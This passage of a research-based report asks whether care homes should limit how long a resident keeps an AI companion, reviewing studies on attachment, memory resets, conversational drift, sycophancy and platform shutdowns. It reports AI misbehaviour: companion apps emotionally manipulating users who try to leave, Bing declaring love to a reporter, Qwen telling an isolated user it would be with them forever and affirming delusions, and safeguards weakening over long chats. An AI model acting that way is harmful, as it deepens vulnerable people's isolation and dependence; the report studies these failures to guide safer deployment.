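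The same problem affects any study of people who chose a companion for themselves. A widower with no visitors is more likely than a man with a busy household to ring Nell every evening, and he would be lonelier even if Nell had no effect on him. Folk and Dunn put both possibilities in the title of their 2026 paper, *How does turning to AI for companionship predict loneliness and vice versa?*. Following the same people over time helps, because researchers can compare how each person was at the start with how they are later.

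In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, a platform where people talk to fictional and user-made characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. They scored how intensively each person used chatbots based on daily minutes of use, the number of chatbots the person confided in, and how much chatbots had become part of the person's routine.

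People who used chatbots more intensively at the first survey tended to do so at the second, a year later. Each standard deviation of difference in initial use predicted a difference of 0.43 standard deviations in later use. More intensive use at the second survey was associated with slightly lower well-being (0.08 standard deviations for each standard deviation of use), after the researchers controlled for use and well-being at the first. Intensive use at the first survey had no significant direct association with well-being a year later.

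Zhang and colleagues think chatbots displace human company. At the second survey, people who used chatbots more intensively spent less time with others in person (a coefficient of −0.17), and people who spent more time with others had higher well-being (0.14). Multiplying the two coefficients gives a very small indirect effect of chatbot use on well-being, about −0.02.

The researchers measured chatbot use, human company and well-being together in the second survey, so it is uncertain which changed first. A woman whose closest friend had just moved away would have less company, feel worse and perhaps talk to a chatbot more, without the chatbot causing any of it. Zhang and colleagues replaced people's use at the second survey with simulated values closer to their use a year earlier. The association with well-being stayed negative but weakened. It could have weakened because unhappy people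 were turning to chatbots at the time, or because recent use affected well-being more than past use.

The study lost 63% of its participants between surveys, mostly because they had left the recruitment website. Intensive users were less likely to return, so the study lost many of the people whose dependence would be most worrying. The researchers used a statistical correction for this, but it can only partly make up for the missing data. Of the 439 participants who returned, 108 (about a quarter) had stopped using chatbots within a year without anyone imposing a cap.

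In *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026) asked 114 adults why they used AI and, a year later, how hard they found it to control their use and how much it interfered with the rest of their lives. Most reported little trouble. The average score was 1.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, and only seven people scored above the midpoint.

Stronger motives for using AI, of every kind, predicted more problematic use a year later. The difference in score per standard deviation of motivation ranged from 0.20 points for people who wanted information or practical help to 0.33 points for people who wanted company. What people used AI for seemed to matter more than how often they used it. Using it to manage feelings or overcome difficulties accounted for 77% of the link between wanting company and problematic use, while frequency of use accounted for 22% in a separate calculation.

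Those percentages probably overstate how much emotional use explains problematic use. Suh and colleagues measured both in the same survey, and their scale for problematic use draws on one that includes turning to AI to relieve helplessness or anxiety, so the two measures overlap somewhat by design.

Loneliness at the start did not predict problematic use more than a year later (a correlation of 0.03), but people with more problematic use were lonelier at the final survey (0.29). This is some evidence that lonely people are not bound to become problem users, though 114 people are too few to rule out a modest effect. Older participants reported more problematic use, which could matter in a care home, but only four participants were over 65.

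### Tenure, daily use or the AI's manner

A care home worried about the widower could change how long he keeps Nell, how many minutes a day he talks to it, or how it behaves. Each change needs a different rule, and the evidence is better for some than for others.

The evidence is strongest for the effect of the AI's manner, because Kirk and colleagues assigned it at random. Warmer behaviour increased attachment up to a setting of +0.5, but attachment was lower at +1, where the friendliness may have become off-putting. The researchers also tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and estimated that the median model from 2025 behaved like their AI at a setting of +0.28, fairly close to the setting that produced the most attachment.

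*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) describes an audit of five major companion platforms, all of which used emotional manipulation when people tried to leave. One companion told the user that it existed solely for them. In experiments, these tactics kept people talking longer.

De Freitas argues that these farewells exploit the urge to look after others as well as the need for comfort, so leaving means both giving up a source of comfort and abandoning someone who seems to need help. Older people who have lost the relatives or pets they used to care for may be especially susceptible, though this prediction still needs testing. If Nell pleads with the widower when he says goodnight, the deployer should stop that immediately, however long he has known Nell.

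Kirk and colleagues also randomly assigned the subject of the conversations. Emotional conversations raised people's reliance on the AI by 8.6 points compared with policy debates, while relationship-seeking behaviour raised it by only 2.7. The gap between emotional and policy conversations grew from 7.2 points to 10.1 over the month. Since both groups were approaching the same ending, this growth is the trial's best sign that time itself can deepen reliance. A care home would find the result hard to act on, because a widower allowed to talk only about government policy would lose most of his reason to call.

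The evidence on daily use is weaker. Longer conversations were associated with worse outcomes in Fang and colleagues' trial, and more intensive use was associated with lower well-being among Character.AI users. But people in both studies chose how much to talk, so heavier use may not have caused these outcomes. If daily use turns out to cause harm, the remedy is to limit session length rather than how long an instance stays with one person.

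Of the possible predictors of dependence, how long someone has used an AI has the least support. When Zhang and colleagues first surveyed their Character.AI users, half had been on the platform for more than a year. How long they had been on it did not predict how intensively they used chatbots a year later, whether they had stopped, or their well-being (coefficient 0.02, confidence interval −0.04 to 0.08).

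This is the most direct evidence on tenure, but it has important gaps. It measures time on the platform, not time with one persona, since everyone in the study had talked to at least three characters. The analysis also adjusts for how people felt at the first survey, so it would miss any harm that long use had already done. The study did not include people who had already quit the platform.

In an earlier experiment by Chandra and colleagues, 89 people talked to an AI about social and emotional matters for at least ten minutes a day for five weeks, while another 60 used AI as they normally would. The first group became more attached to the AI, but not more dependent on it. Suh and colleagues followed up with 114 of the participants a year later and found no reliable difference between the groups in dependence, problematic use or loneliness. The groups were small enough to hide a moderate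 lasting effect, but a few weeks of daily emotional conversation did not clearly make people dependent.

Even if long use of one AI causes dependence, replacing the AI might not undo it. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, 110 people who already had AI companions talked to a plain new chatbot once a week for four weeks. In the third week, they began to see it much as they saw their own companions. Mann suspected something similar about patients whose clinic rotated their therapists.

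These findings leave it uncertain how dependent the widower would be in his third year. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, each person's daily conversations totaled at most 3 hours and 20 minutes, which the widower reaches in five evenings. We also can't simply extend the trend, because separation distress rising by 1.92 points a week would go from zero to the top of the scale in a year.

Surveys include people who have had companions for longer, but they cannot show how those people changed. Sahandi and Banks (2026), in *Self-Expansion Through AI*, analysed a survey of 467 people who had created their companions an average of 19 months earlier. Those with the closest bonds felt much more connected and cared for than people who treated the AI as a tool, but their loneliness differed only slightly. A companion may comfort people without making them less lonely, or lonelier people may form closer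 bonds and get enough comfort to reduce their loneliness to about the same level as other users.

A better test would recruit people who had kept one companion for a year or more and randomly assign some to a planned ending while the others continued. Researchers would need to measure loneliness, contact with other people and control over companion use before telling anyone about the ending, and again several months after it. The trial would have to take companions away from people who wanted to keep them, which is a serious ethical objection. A deployer that imposed a two-year cap on everyone would do the same to far more people, with no comparison group to show whether it had helped.

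## Would erasing the AI's memory reduce attachment?

A deployer worried about the widower's attachment to Nell could erase her memory and change nothing else. He would still have her voice, her manner and the call after supper, so a reset seems gentler than ending the calls. The case for a reset depends on his attachment coming from their two years of shared history, so that he would be less attached once she forgot it.

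Social penetration theory, which Irwin Altman and Dalmas Taylor proposed in 1973, gives a reason to think that erasing an AI's memory might reduce attachment. It holds that people grow close by telling each other more things, and more intimate things, over time. If the AI forgets, these disclosures can't accumulate. The widower could describe his wife's last illness on Monday, and on Tuesday the AI would have no record that he had ever been married. Kirk and colleagues similarly expected that restricting a model's access to information about its user might limit attachment, so they randomised memory as well as manner in their four-week trial.

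### A month with an AI that forgets

For some participants in that trial, the AI started afresh each time, which amounts to a reset every night.

People noticed whether the AI had their history, rating its memory of them at 83.6 on a scale from 0 to 100 when it did and 33.0 when it did not. Yet memory had no effect on how engaging, likeable or helpful they found it, or on their emotional or social health. It improved a few signs of a closer relationship, but most measures did not change.

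Memory slightly changed how people saw the AI. It moved their ratings 3.0 points toward "friend" on a 100-point scale from "tool" to "friend", and raised their impression that AI seems conscious by 4.5 points. A warmer manner raised the same two ratings by 14.5 and 11.0 points.

The trial was large enough for its null results to be somewhat informative. The confidence interval for the shift towards "friend" ran from 0.5 to 5.5 points, or about 2.5 points either side of the estimate. If the other 100-point ratings were about as precise, Kirk and colleagues would probably have detected an effect of memory much larger than five points. Five points is about half the effect that a warmer manner had on feeling understood.

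A warm AI can also seem to remember when it doesn't. Among people whose AI had no access to past conversations, those with a relationship-seeking version rated it 13.2 points more personalised than those with a relationship-avoiding version did, about a quarter of the difference that real memory made. People may not ask what a remark like "that sounds like you" is based on. If the deployer erased Nell's notes but kept her warmth, some of the feeling of being known might survive the reset.

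Half the conversations were debates about UK policy, in which the AI had little to remember except opinions. The main analysis estimates a single effect of memory across these debates and the personal conversations. If memory mattered only to people discussing their own lives, that estimate would understate its effect on them.

### Five days of relationship advice

A Google DeepMind trial avoids this problem because everyone in it talked about personal matters. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) asked people to talk to an AI about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day. They analysed data from 992 people who completed all five days.

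The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three versions. The control version kept nothing from one day to the next. The memory version used a running summary of earlier sessions, much as Nell does. The survey version kept nothing from the conversations but had a fixed profile of the person that a model had written from a long questionnaire about personality, work, hobbies, values and recent events.

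People's closeness to the AI rose by 0.15 points with each daily session, whichever version they used. Average closeness over the week was 4.16 for the control version, 4.18 for the version with memory and 4.22 for the version with a survey profile, and none of the differences was significant. Repeated conversations seem to have increased closeness more than memory did. The topics may also have contributed to the increase, since they went from describing a good relationship on the first day to planning a difficult conversation on the last.

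The table compares the memory version with the control. Akbulut and colleagues corrected some results for the number of comparisons they made, because about one comparison in twenty will look significant by chance at the usual threshold. They didn't correct their exploratory results, so those are better treated as tentative.

| Outcome | Memory compared with no memory | Corrected? |
|---|---|---|
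| Closeness, average over the week | +0.03 (not significant) | Yes |
| Daily growth in closeness | +0.03 (not significant) | Yes |
| Daily growth in how intimate people thought the conversation was | +0.04 (not significant) | Yes |
| Impossible suggestions accepted from the AI | +0.12 (not significant) | Yes |
| Comfort asking people for advice | No significant difference | Yes |
| Plausible suggestions accepted from the AI | +0.48 (p = 0.027) | No |
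| Daily growth in pieces of personal information shared | +0.10 (p = 0.011) | No |
| Agreement that it is acceptable to seek care from chatbots | −0.18 (p = 0.036) | No |

The suggestions came from a separate task on the last day, in which people looked for new uses for a household object and the AI offered ideas, some of them impossible. People who had used the memory version accepted more of the plausible ideas but no more of the impossible ones. That could mean they were more willing to listen to the AI but no worse at spotting nonsense.

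The result on personal information is more relevant to the widower. The researchers counted disclosures in the transcripts, and the count rose faster with memory than without it. But people whose AI had memory did not rate their conversations as more intimate, so they may have told it more without noticing. However, the difference in the average count over the week (3.34 with memory, 3.04 without) just missed significance after correction.

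Memory does not explain the changes in people's comfort with human advisers. After five days, people in the memory group were less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice than at the start, but so were people in the control group, whose AI recalled nothing. The survey group did not become less comfortable, and it ended significantly more comfortable with experts than the control group. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that an AI seems more like a human confidant when it recalls yesterday's conversation, and more like a machine when it draws on questionnaire answers. This would not account for the decline in the control group.

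Some of the differences between groups may not come from memory. On the first day, when the memory version had nothing to remember, its users were already less inclined to take its advice. The researchers think the cause may be instructions on personalising replies that only the memory version received. Those instructions also required the AI to be subtle. It could recommend the library as a good quiet place to study, but was not supposed to mention that the person liked quiet places, or that it had a summary of past conversations. Nell asks about the knee outright, so a test of discreet memory may be a poor guide to a companion that makes a point of remembering.

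### Never having a memory and losing one

Neither trial took memory away from an AI that had it. The AIs without memory never had it, so their users did not come to expect it. The trials therefore show that designing a companion without memory would do little to prevent attachment in the first days or weeks, but they did not test what happens when a companion that has remembered someone for two years suddenly stops remembering.

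The memory version in the Google DeepMind trial also had little to remember. By the fifth day, it had summaries of four conversations, or 60 to 80 minutes of talk, while the widower has spent about 490 hours on the phone to Nell. Memory might matter only once there is a lot of it, and the trial doesn't rule this out. Given the standard error of the estimate for daily growth in closeness, closeness could have been growing up to about 60% faster with memory than without, or about 20% slower. A difference at the top of that range would be large after a year.

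The trials paid volunteers to talk at times and on topics the researchers chose. The Google DeepMind model also had instructions to help them explore the day's topic. Someone who talks to an AI companion because he has no one else to tell about his day might care far more about being remembered than someone completing a task for $20 an hour.

These are reasons to think memory may matter, but they don't justify the two-year reset. The AIs without memory forgot every night, whereas Nell's notes would soon fill up again after a single reset. If nightly forgetting hardly reduced attachment, a single reset probably wouldn't either, unless the shock of it drove the widower away.

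Erasing the AI's memory might reduce attachment. If Nell asks a man after a reset whether his wife will be joining him for supper, he may conclude that he has been talking to a machine that kept notes, and lose interest. Some advocates of a reset might welcome this as a useful reminder that Nell is a machine, but he presumably knows that already, and knowing may not protect him. In a study of posts about companion chatbots, awareness that the AI was artificial did not prevent guilt, grief or distress.

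### What users say about a shared past

That study is the best argument that memory matters more than the trials suggest. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, analysed 17,053 quotations from 3,930 Reddit posts that a language model had classified as probably written by teenagers. They concluded that three features make a relationship with an AI feel mutual: the AI responds to what the user has just said, carries on from earlier conversations, and seems to be somebody in particular.

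Only the second of these depends on stored memory, and only in part. One user who wanted a familiar character back listed its wording, emojis and excited punctuation as missing. A change of model can remove all of those while leaving the conversation history intact. Nell could also lose every note about the widower but keep her turns of phrase. By this account, he would miss the notes but still have a companion that answers him and sounds like Nell.

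He would also have his own memories. If the deployer deleted Nell's record of the evening he first talked about the funeral, he would still remember telling her. One user in the study sometimes remembered an event and could not tell whether it had happened in ordinary life or in a chat, though that case is unusual.

The posts cannot show that memory causes attachment. Namvarpour and colleagues looked for posts about overreliance, and their filter gave extra points to posts that mentioned attachment together with distress or damage to social life. People who used a companion for a month and then gradually stopped would rarely appear in the sample. The researchers also could not verify anyone's age, and findings about fifteen-year-olds may not apply to widowers.

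The posts and the trials could both be right if memory does little to start a bond but becomes part of it later. In the first weeks, people respond to an AI that is attentive and pleasant, whether or not it remembers them. After a year, they rely on not having to explain who their daughter is, and they feel slighted when the AI forgets. This is a guess, since nobody in the trials used the AI for long enough to test it. If it is correct, late in the relationship is the worst time for a reset, because memory has already strengthened the bond and losing it will hurt most.

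A deployer could study this without erasing anything. It could ask long-standing users for permission to block their companion's memory for two weeks, choose at random who goes first, and compare their attachment and loneliness with those of users who are still waiting. It would restore every companion's memory at the end.

### What a reset would cost

The best-known study of memory in an AI for isolated people comes from South Korea, where the voice chatbot CareCall makes check-in calls to people who live alone or have little contact with others. In 2024, Eunkyung Jo and colleagues reported on a version with long-term memory, using 1,252 call logs and interviews with nine users. They found that memory encouraged people to disclose more about their health and made the chatbot feel familiar. Memory worked less well with chronic conditions and caused some privacy problems.

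This study was not a randomised trial, included only nine interviews, and used a much weaker language model than current ones. But its result on disclosure agrees with the transcripts from Google DeepMind. On present evidence, memory seems to do more to make people talk than to make them feel close. A reset is therefore a poor choice in a care home. It might barely reduce the widower's attachment, while he stops mentioning his sleep or his tablets to a companion that no longer has a record of what he takes.

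The most serious loss from erasing Nell's memory would be what he has said only once. He talks about his daughter every evening, so Nell will soon hear about her again. But he may not repeat that he dislikes discussing the hospital until Nell has brought it up. If his own memory is failing, he may be unable to repeat some of what he told Nell.

Privacy is a better reason to erase memories than attachment is. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people's willingness to share personal information averaged 68.2 out of 100 across all versions of the AI, while the other signs of attachment averaged between 42 and 50. People told even the coldest AI private things. After two years, Nell's store probably also contains a lot about the widower's family, none of whom agreed to it. Deleting what nobody needs would protect them all if the supplier were hacked or sold. Selective deletion throughout the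 two years would do this better than waiting until month 24, which would leave the data exposed for most of that time.

A reset may not be final. INGENIO, a research institute in Valencia, describes people who lost an AI partner and kept screenshots or whole chat histories, much as others keep love letters. Some felt the files preserved the partner's "existence". If the software accepts documents, a user could give such a file to the companion after a reset. The widower probably wouldn't know how, but his daughter might do it for him.

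### Keeping some memories and not others

The deployer could limit what Nell remembers without erasing everything, most simply by letting the widower edit her memory. Namvarpour and colleagues recommend memory that users can control and take with them, and Akbulut and colleagues want people to be able to find and remove what they have shared. As the transcripts show, someone who has disclosed more than he realises will not go looking for it, so the software should first show him what it has stored. Since he uses Nell by telephone, she could read out the week's new notes every Sunday and ask which to keep. This would improve his privacy, but he might well keep every note that strengthens his attachment to her.

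Memory that fades sounds closer to how people forget. Suppose every mention of a fact adds 1 to its strength, the strength halves every 30 days, and the software deletes the fact when its strength falls below 0.25. For a fact that he mentioned on days t₁, t₂ and so on, the strength on day t is:

s(t) = Σ 2^(−(t − tᵢ)/30)

The strength of a single remark falls to 0.25 after 60 days, and the remark then disappears. If he mentions his wife every evening, the strength of her name levels off at about 44, and it would take more than seven months without a mention to disappear. So this rule keeps the subjects he cares about most and discards his one request about the hospital. That is bad for his care and roughly the opposite of what a deployer worried about attachment would want. Exempting instructions and medical facts from fading would fix the problem with his care but not the problem with attachment.

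The remaining option is to sort memories by subject, keeping health facts and deleting intimate details. Jo and colleagues took a similar view of CareCall, arguing that designers should decide which topics to remember based on the service's purpose. Sorting is difficult because a single remark can contain both kinds of information. If the widower says that he hasn't slept since the anniversary of his wife's death, the software could record only that he has slept badly since 3 March. A nurse could act on that, but Nell would then ask him cheerfully how he was sleeping, with no record of why he wasn't, and he might find that colder than if Nell had forgotten him altogether.

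A fixed profile avoids some of this, and the survey version in the Google DeepMind trial roughly tests one. People felt as close to it as to the other versions, so it would not reduce attachment either. But it was the only version whose users kept their confidence in human advisers, and it did not clearly increase how much they disclosed. The finding about confidence is based on one significant result for experts and a borderline one for friends, after five days. Still, the design would suit a care home. When the widower moves in, staff could write half a page with him covering his hearing, his medicines, his late wife's name, his daughter's visits and the subjects he prefers to avoid, then review it with him twice a year. The home would keep the page in his care record, so it would remain available after a reset, a new supplier or a change from Nell to Tom.

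## Does an AI become less reliable as a conversation grows?

A deployer might also want to reset Nell because her behaviour may get worse as text builds up in her context. An AI that answers a man sensibly at first might agree with almost anything he says forty minutes later. If the same thing happened over two years, the deployer would have a reason to cap the relationship even with a resident who felt no attachment to her.

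### How earlier replies shape later ones

*SPINE* (2026), a test of how models hold up against persistent users, writes the text that a model has to continue at turn t as:

hₜ₋₁ = (u₁, y₁, …, uₜ₋₁, yₜ₋₁, uₜ)

Here each u is something the user said and each y is one of the model's own replies, so the model is partly continuing its own text. Suppose the widower says the night nurse has been hiding his letters, and Nell replies that this must be upsetting. The reply is kind, but it treats the accusation as true, and it stays in the context. When he mentions the nurse again, more sympathy is the natural continuation. After ten exchanges, the text reads like a conversation between two people who both accept that the nurse is hiding the letters. Role-play and flattery can build up in the same way.

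The deployer's instructions also become a smaller share of the context as the conversation grows. If Nell's persona description is 400 words and the conversation runs at 130 words a minute, the description is about 75% of the context after one minute and 7% after forty. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by Li and colleagues that models drifted significantly from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation. Li and colleagues suspected that the model attends less to its instructions as the conversation gets longer. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with people or flatter them even when that makes its answers less accurate, may add to the drift, because training rewards replies that people like.

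### Bing's limit of five turns

Microsoft ran into this problem in February 2023, when it let early testers try a chat version of its Bing search engine. The chatbot told a *New York Times* reporter that it loved him and that he and his wife did not love each other, according to *Bing Unbound*, a roundup of such incidents. Microsoft first said that 15 or more questions could confuse the model about what it was answering and lead it to respond in a tone the company had not intended, MSPoweruser reported.

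On 17 February, Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* announced a limit of five turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and one reply. Microsoft said most people found their answer within five turns, and only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. Four days later, it raised the limits to six and 60 (Comeau, 2023, *Microsoft Is Now Limiting Bing Chat Questions*). gHacks' *Microsoft pumps Bing Chat sessions to 8 turns* reports a further increase and says that users who reached the limit had to start a new chat before Bing would reply again.

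This was a session limit, so anyone could still come back to Bing every day for years. Microsoft was relying on an empty context to restore the model's behaviour. Five turns suited a search engine but would be too few for the widower's conversations with Nell.

### OpenAI's reports on long conversations

More than two years later, OpenAI described a more serious version of the problem. In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), it said that ChatGPT's safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions" because parts of the model's safety training may degrade. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but give an answer that breaks its rules after many more messages.

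OpenAI then began to test for this. In October, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that its latest models were over 95% reliable on a new set of long conversations chosen because they were likely to go wrong. According to the system card (safety report) for GPT-5.1, OpenAI typically fills the earlier turns of such tests with bad replies from past models. This directly tests whether a model will keep giving bad replies once a conversation contains them. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reported that safe responses in long conversations had improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others, but did not give the underlying rates.

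Progress has not been steady. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card from August, describes long conversations with simulated users who react to what the model says. In the self-harm conversations, 90.1% of GPT-5.6 Sol's replies complied with policy, compared with 96.7% for the model it replaced. OpenAI designed these conversations to be difficult, and saw no such increase in violations in live use. A month later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that the next model was significantly harder to talk out of its safeguards, including over longer exchanges.

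The August result matters to a care home because Nell could become less safe in long conversations if the supplier moves her to a newer model, even if her name, voice and notes stay the same. None of these results gives the failure rate turn by turn, so the home can't use them to work out how long a call can safely be.

### Drift within one conversation

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied how models' internal activity changes during a conversation. They recorded this activity while three open models played 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. The difference between a model's average activity across roles and its activity when behaving normally defines a direction, which they call the Assistant Axis. A reply's position along this axis indicates how far the model has moved from the helpful assistant its developer trained.

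The researchers then had other AIs play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed close to the assistant when the subject was coding or writing, but moved away from it when the simulated user talked through emotional problems or pressed them about their own nature.

In one of the emotional conversations, Qwen 3 32B told a user who was withdrawing from other people, "I will be with you forever", and did not encourage the user to see anyone else. In another conversation, a user who believed they were discovering a conscious AI said their family was worried, and Qwen assured the user that they were not losing touch with reality.

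The subject of a conversation may matter more than its length, however. The user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position on the axis, but only about 10% of the change from its previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that the model's position depends mainly on what the user has just said rather than on where the model was before. In one case, a few practical questions brought a model back to its usual behaviour. The user's messages also depend on the model's earlier replies, so user and model can still lead each other astray. But if the widower goes straight back to his wife's death after a restart, the drift may begin again within minutes, while a question about the football might have helped without a restart.

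A companion is also supposed to differ from the standard assistant. Lu and colleagues found that models further from the assistant were more likely to give harmful replies, but the role mattered too. A model playing an angel was about as far away as one playing a demon, but gave fewer harmful replies. Nell's distance from the assistant would therefore be a poor warning sign by itself, and a change from her usual distance might be a better one.

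Developers can limit this drift without ending the conversation. Lu and colleagues' method, activation capping, sets a minimum position on the axis:

h′ = h − min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0) × v

Here h is the model's internal state, v is the axis, ⟨h, v⟩ is the current position and τ is the minimum. If τ is 10 and the position is 12, nothing changes. If the position falls to 6, the formula adds 4 to bring it back to 10. In tests on two models, capping cut harmful replies to prompts designed to change the model's persona by nearly 60%, without making the models worse at other tasks. In a replay of the conversation with the isolated user, the capped model still offered comfort but also suggested contact with other people. A care home could not use this method itself, because it requires access to the model's internals. The three models studied were also fairly small, and none was among the most advanced.

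An AI's manner also drifts, which matters to a deployer that has made its companion less warm to limit attachment. *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) gave three models a cold persona and tested each in conversation for 100 turns. All three became warmer and more humanlike. At two exchanges a minute, the widower's call has 80 turns, so Nell might start out reserved and become affectionate by the end.

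Models can also give way on facts. In an example from *SPINE*, a model correctly explained how a device worked, stood by its answer under pressure at turn 9, and abandoned it at turn 12. A five-turn test would have passed that model. But a failure late in a conversation does not prove that length weakened the model, because a longer conversation also gives it more chances to fail. If the risk were a constant 2% per turn, the chance of at least one failure in n turns would be:

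1 − 0.98ⁿ

If a model has a constant 2% chance of failing on each turn, its chance of failing at least once is about 10% over five turns and 40% over 25, even though it is no less reliable on the last turn than on the first. Researchers therefore need the failure rate at each turn to tell whether a model is becoming less reliable or just has more chances to fail. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) measured this rate with hostile simulated users and found that only about 45% of replies were safe by the eleventh level of the conversation, though it does not attribute the whole decline to accumulated context.

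The widower is not trying to make Nell fail, so his risk is probably much lower. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) is closer to his situation because it examined how chatbots respond to delusional beliefs. ChatGPT-5 was less sycophantic than GPT-4o and reinforced delusions less, but even updated models still reinforced them substantially. Conversations with almost the same overall score developed very differently from turn to turn. Models also behaved differently in the ordinary chat window than through the API, which other software uses to connect to them. The supplier should therefore test Nell over the telephone, in calls as long as the widower's.

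### Errors that return through memory

Ending a session clears the conversation but not the AI's saved notes. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) compared these two kinds of context in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. Over two weeks, 38 American students sent a chatbot an average of 90 queries each. The researchers then asked five models about ten personal conflicts in which a Reddit forum had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it gave no hint that the person had done anything wrong.

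| Model | Sycophantic replies with no context | Change with the full two weeks of conversation | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | Not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

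In three of the five models, a short profile of the user increased sycophancy far more than everything the user had said. But the profiles came with an instruction to personalise the reply, which Jain and colleagues think may have had more effect than the facts about the user. Some models also became more agreeable after conversations unrelated to the user, by 15 points in Llama's case. The study compares models with and without context, so it does not show that sycophancy keeps rising week after week.

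In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) found a reason why notes can be worse than the conversation they came from. They generated short conversations in which a user expresses a mistaken belief, then asked the model a related question. The model received either the whole conversation or notes made from it by one of three commercial memory systems. The table shows how often GPT-5.2 switched from a correct answer to the one the user's mistake implied.

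| What the model received | Science and medicine | Moral questions |
|---|---|---|
| The whole conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |
| Notes from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Notes from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |

The memory systems tended to record what the user believed and leave out the assistant's correction. With Mem0, the rate on the moral questions was nearly the same whether the assistant had supported the user's mistake (43.7%) or challenged it (42.1%). It fell to 6.9% if the user then admitted the mistake.

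The widower might tell Nell that his tablets are making him forgetful and he would be better off without them. Nell tells him to ask the nurse before he stops taking anything. The software then stores a note that his tablets make him forgetful and he would prefer to stop. The next evening, Nell starts with a fresh context that already contains an error, because the note includes his complaint but not her advice.

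*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models with sets of 4 to 16 stored memories. The median model failed on 97% of the items designed to provoke sycophancy and on 53% of those that tested whether it would bring a memory into an unrelated subject. The researchers searched for combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, so these are not failure rates for everyday use. GPT-5.2 had the lowest failure rates on both types of item but did badly on Bensal and colleagues' moral questions, so a supplier should not rely on a good score in one test.

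Deleting all memory would prevent these errors but also remove the benefits. Bensal and colleagues found that when the user's stored belief was correct, the notes led a model to correct 72% to 87% of its initial wrong answers to moral questions. They also found that including the assistant's side of the conversation when making notes reduced sycophancy without losing factual recall, as did storing a summary of the exchange instead of isolated snippets.

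### Restarting the call and checking the notes

Drift within a conversation calls for a limit on the length of each conversation. Nell's context already resets every evening, and the software could also restart it halfway through a long call, reloading her persona and a summary of the first twenty minutes. The widower might not notice. But the summary would have to include what both he and Nell said, or the restart could do more harm than letting the call continue.

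Errors in memory are a reason to audit the notes. The second AI that reads the widower's conversations for missed symptoms could also compare each new note with the exchange it came from and flag any that record a belief without the reply. These checks shouldn't wait two years, because the errors Bensal and colleagues reported came from conversations with at most four turns on each side. A bad note from the first week could mislead Nell for 103 weeks before a two-year cap removed it.

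Some context makes an AI safer, which is another reason not to erase everything on a schedule. If the widower says on Monday that he sees no point in going on, and on Thursday asks which of his tablets are dangerous together, the question is alarming only to someone who knows what he said on Monday. For such cases, OpenAI now keeps short "safety summaries" that carry facts about serious risks from one conversation to another for a limited time. In its tests across separate conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant's safe responses improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases. In a care home, a warning like this should also reach a nurse the same evening.

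So far, this evidence doesn't support a tenure cap, but none of it covers anything like two years, and the longest record of real use is the students' two weeks. The case for a cap would be much stronger if Nell became less reliable each year even though every call began with a fresh context and someone had checked her notes. That could happen if hundreds of notes were each accurate but together made the model more likely to agree with him. It could also happen if developers began updating a companion's model from one person's conversations, because a new call would then no longer start from the original model.

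A supplier could check for the first of these now. With users' permission, it could take memory stores that are one month, one year and two years old. It could then give the same model the same test questions with each store unaltered, with an audited copy, and with no memory. If older stores produced more errors even after auditing, there would be a case for rebuilding them from the original conversations. If the rebuilt stores showed the same pattern, a limit on tenure would be the obvious next step.

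## What happens to people when their AI is withdrawn?

A tenure cap would take Nell away from the widower on a date someone else chose. AI companies have already done this to many people, but because they ran out of money, retired a model or reacted to a regulator, not because a relationship had gone on too long. These endings are the closest available test of a cap, because deployers have rarely tried to end relationships well. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *"Death" of a Chatbot*, found no major companion platform that had designed a deliberate ending.

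*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists 30 disruptions on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026. In 11 of them, users lost a whole service, a persona or a model. The other 19 disruptions left the AI running in a changed or restricted form. For example, the companion app Chai tried hiding all but the last 14 days of each chat, which is close to a limit on the age of memories. Users objected that they wanted to return to older conversations and continue them.

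Fifteen of the 30 cases involved safety or compliance, a category that includes copyright claims and app-store policies. Some of these aimed to protect users, as a cap would. Most of the others had commercial causes.

### Replika, Soulmate and Moxie

In February 2023, after action by Italy's data protection authority, the companion app Replika removed erotic role-play. Users had nominally lost only one feature, and their companions kept the same names, but some users described them as hollow or "lobotomized". Julian De Freitas and colleagues called this identity discontinuity, meaning that the companion no longer seemed to be the same individual. They found mourning and worse mental health among users.

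The Soulmate app shut down later that year. Jaime Banks collected written answers from 58 of its users around the time of the closure. Most experienced it as a real loss, and many called it a death, literally or metaphorically. Users often tried to recreate their companion on another platform.

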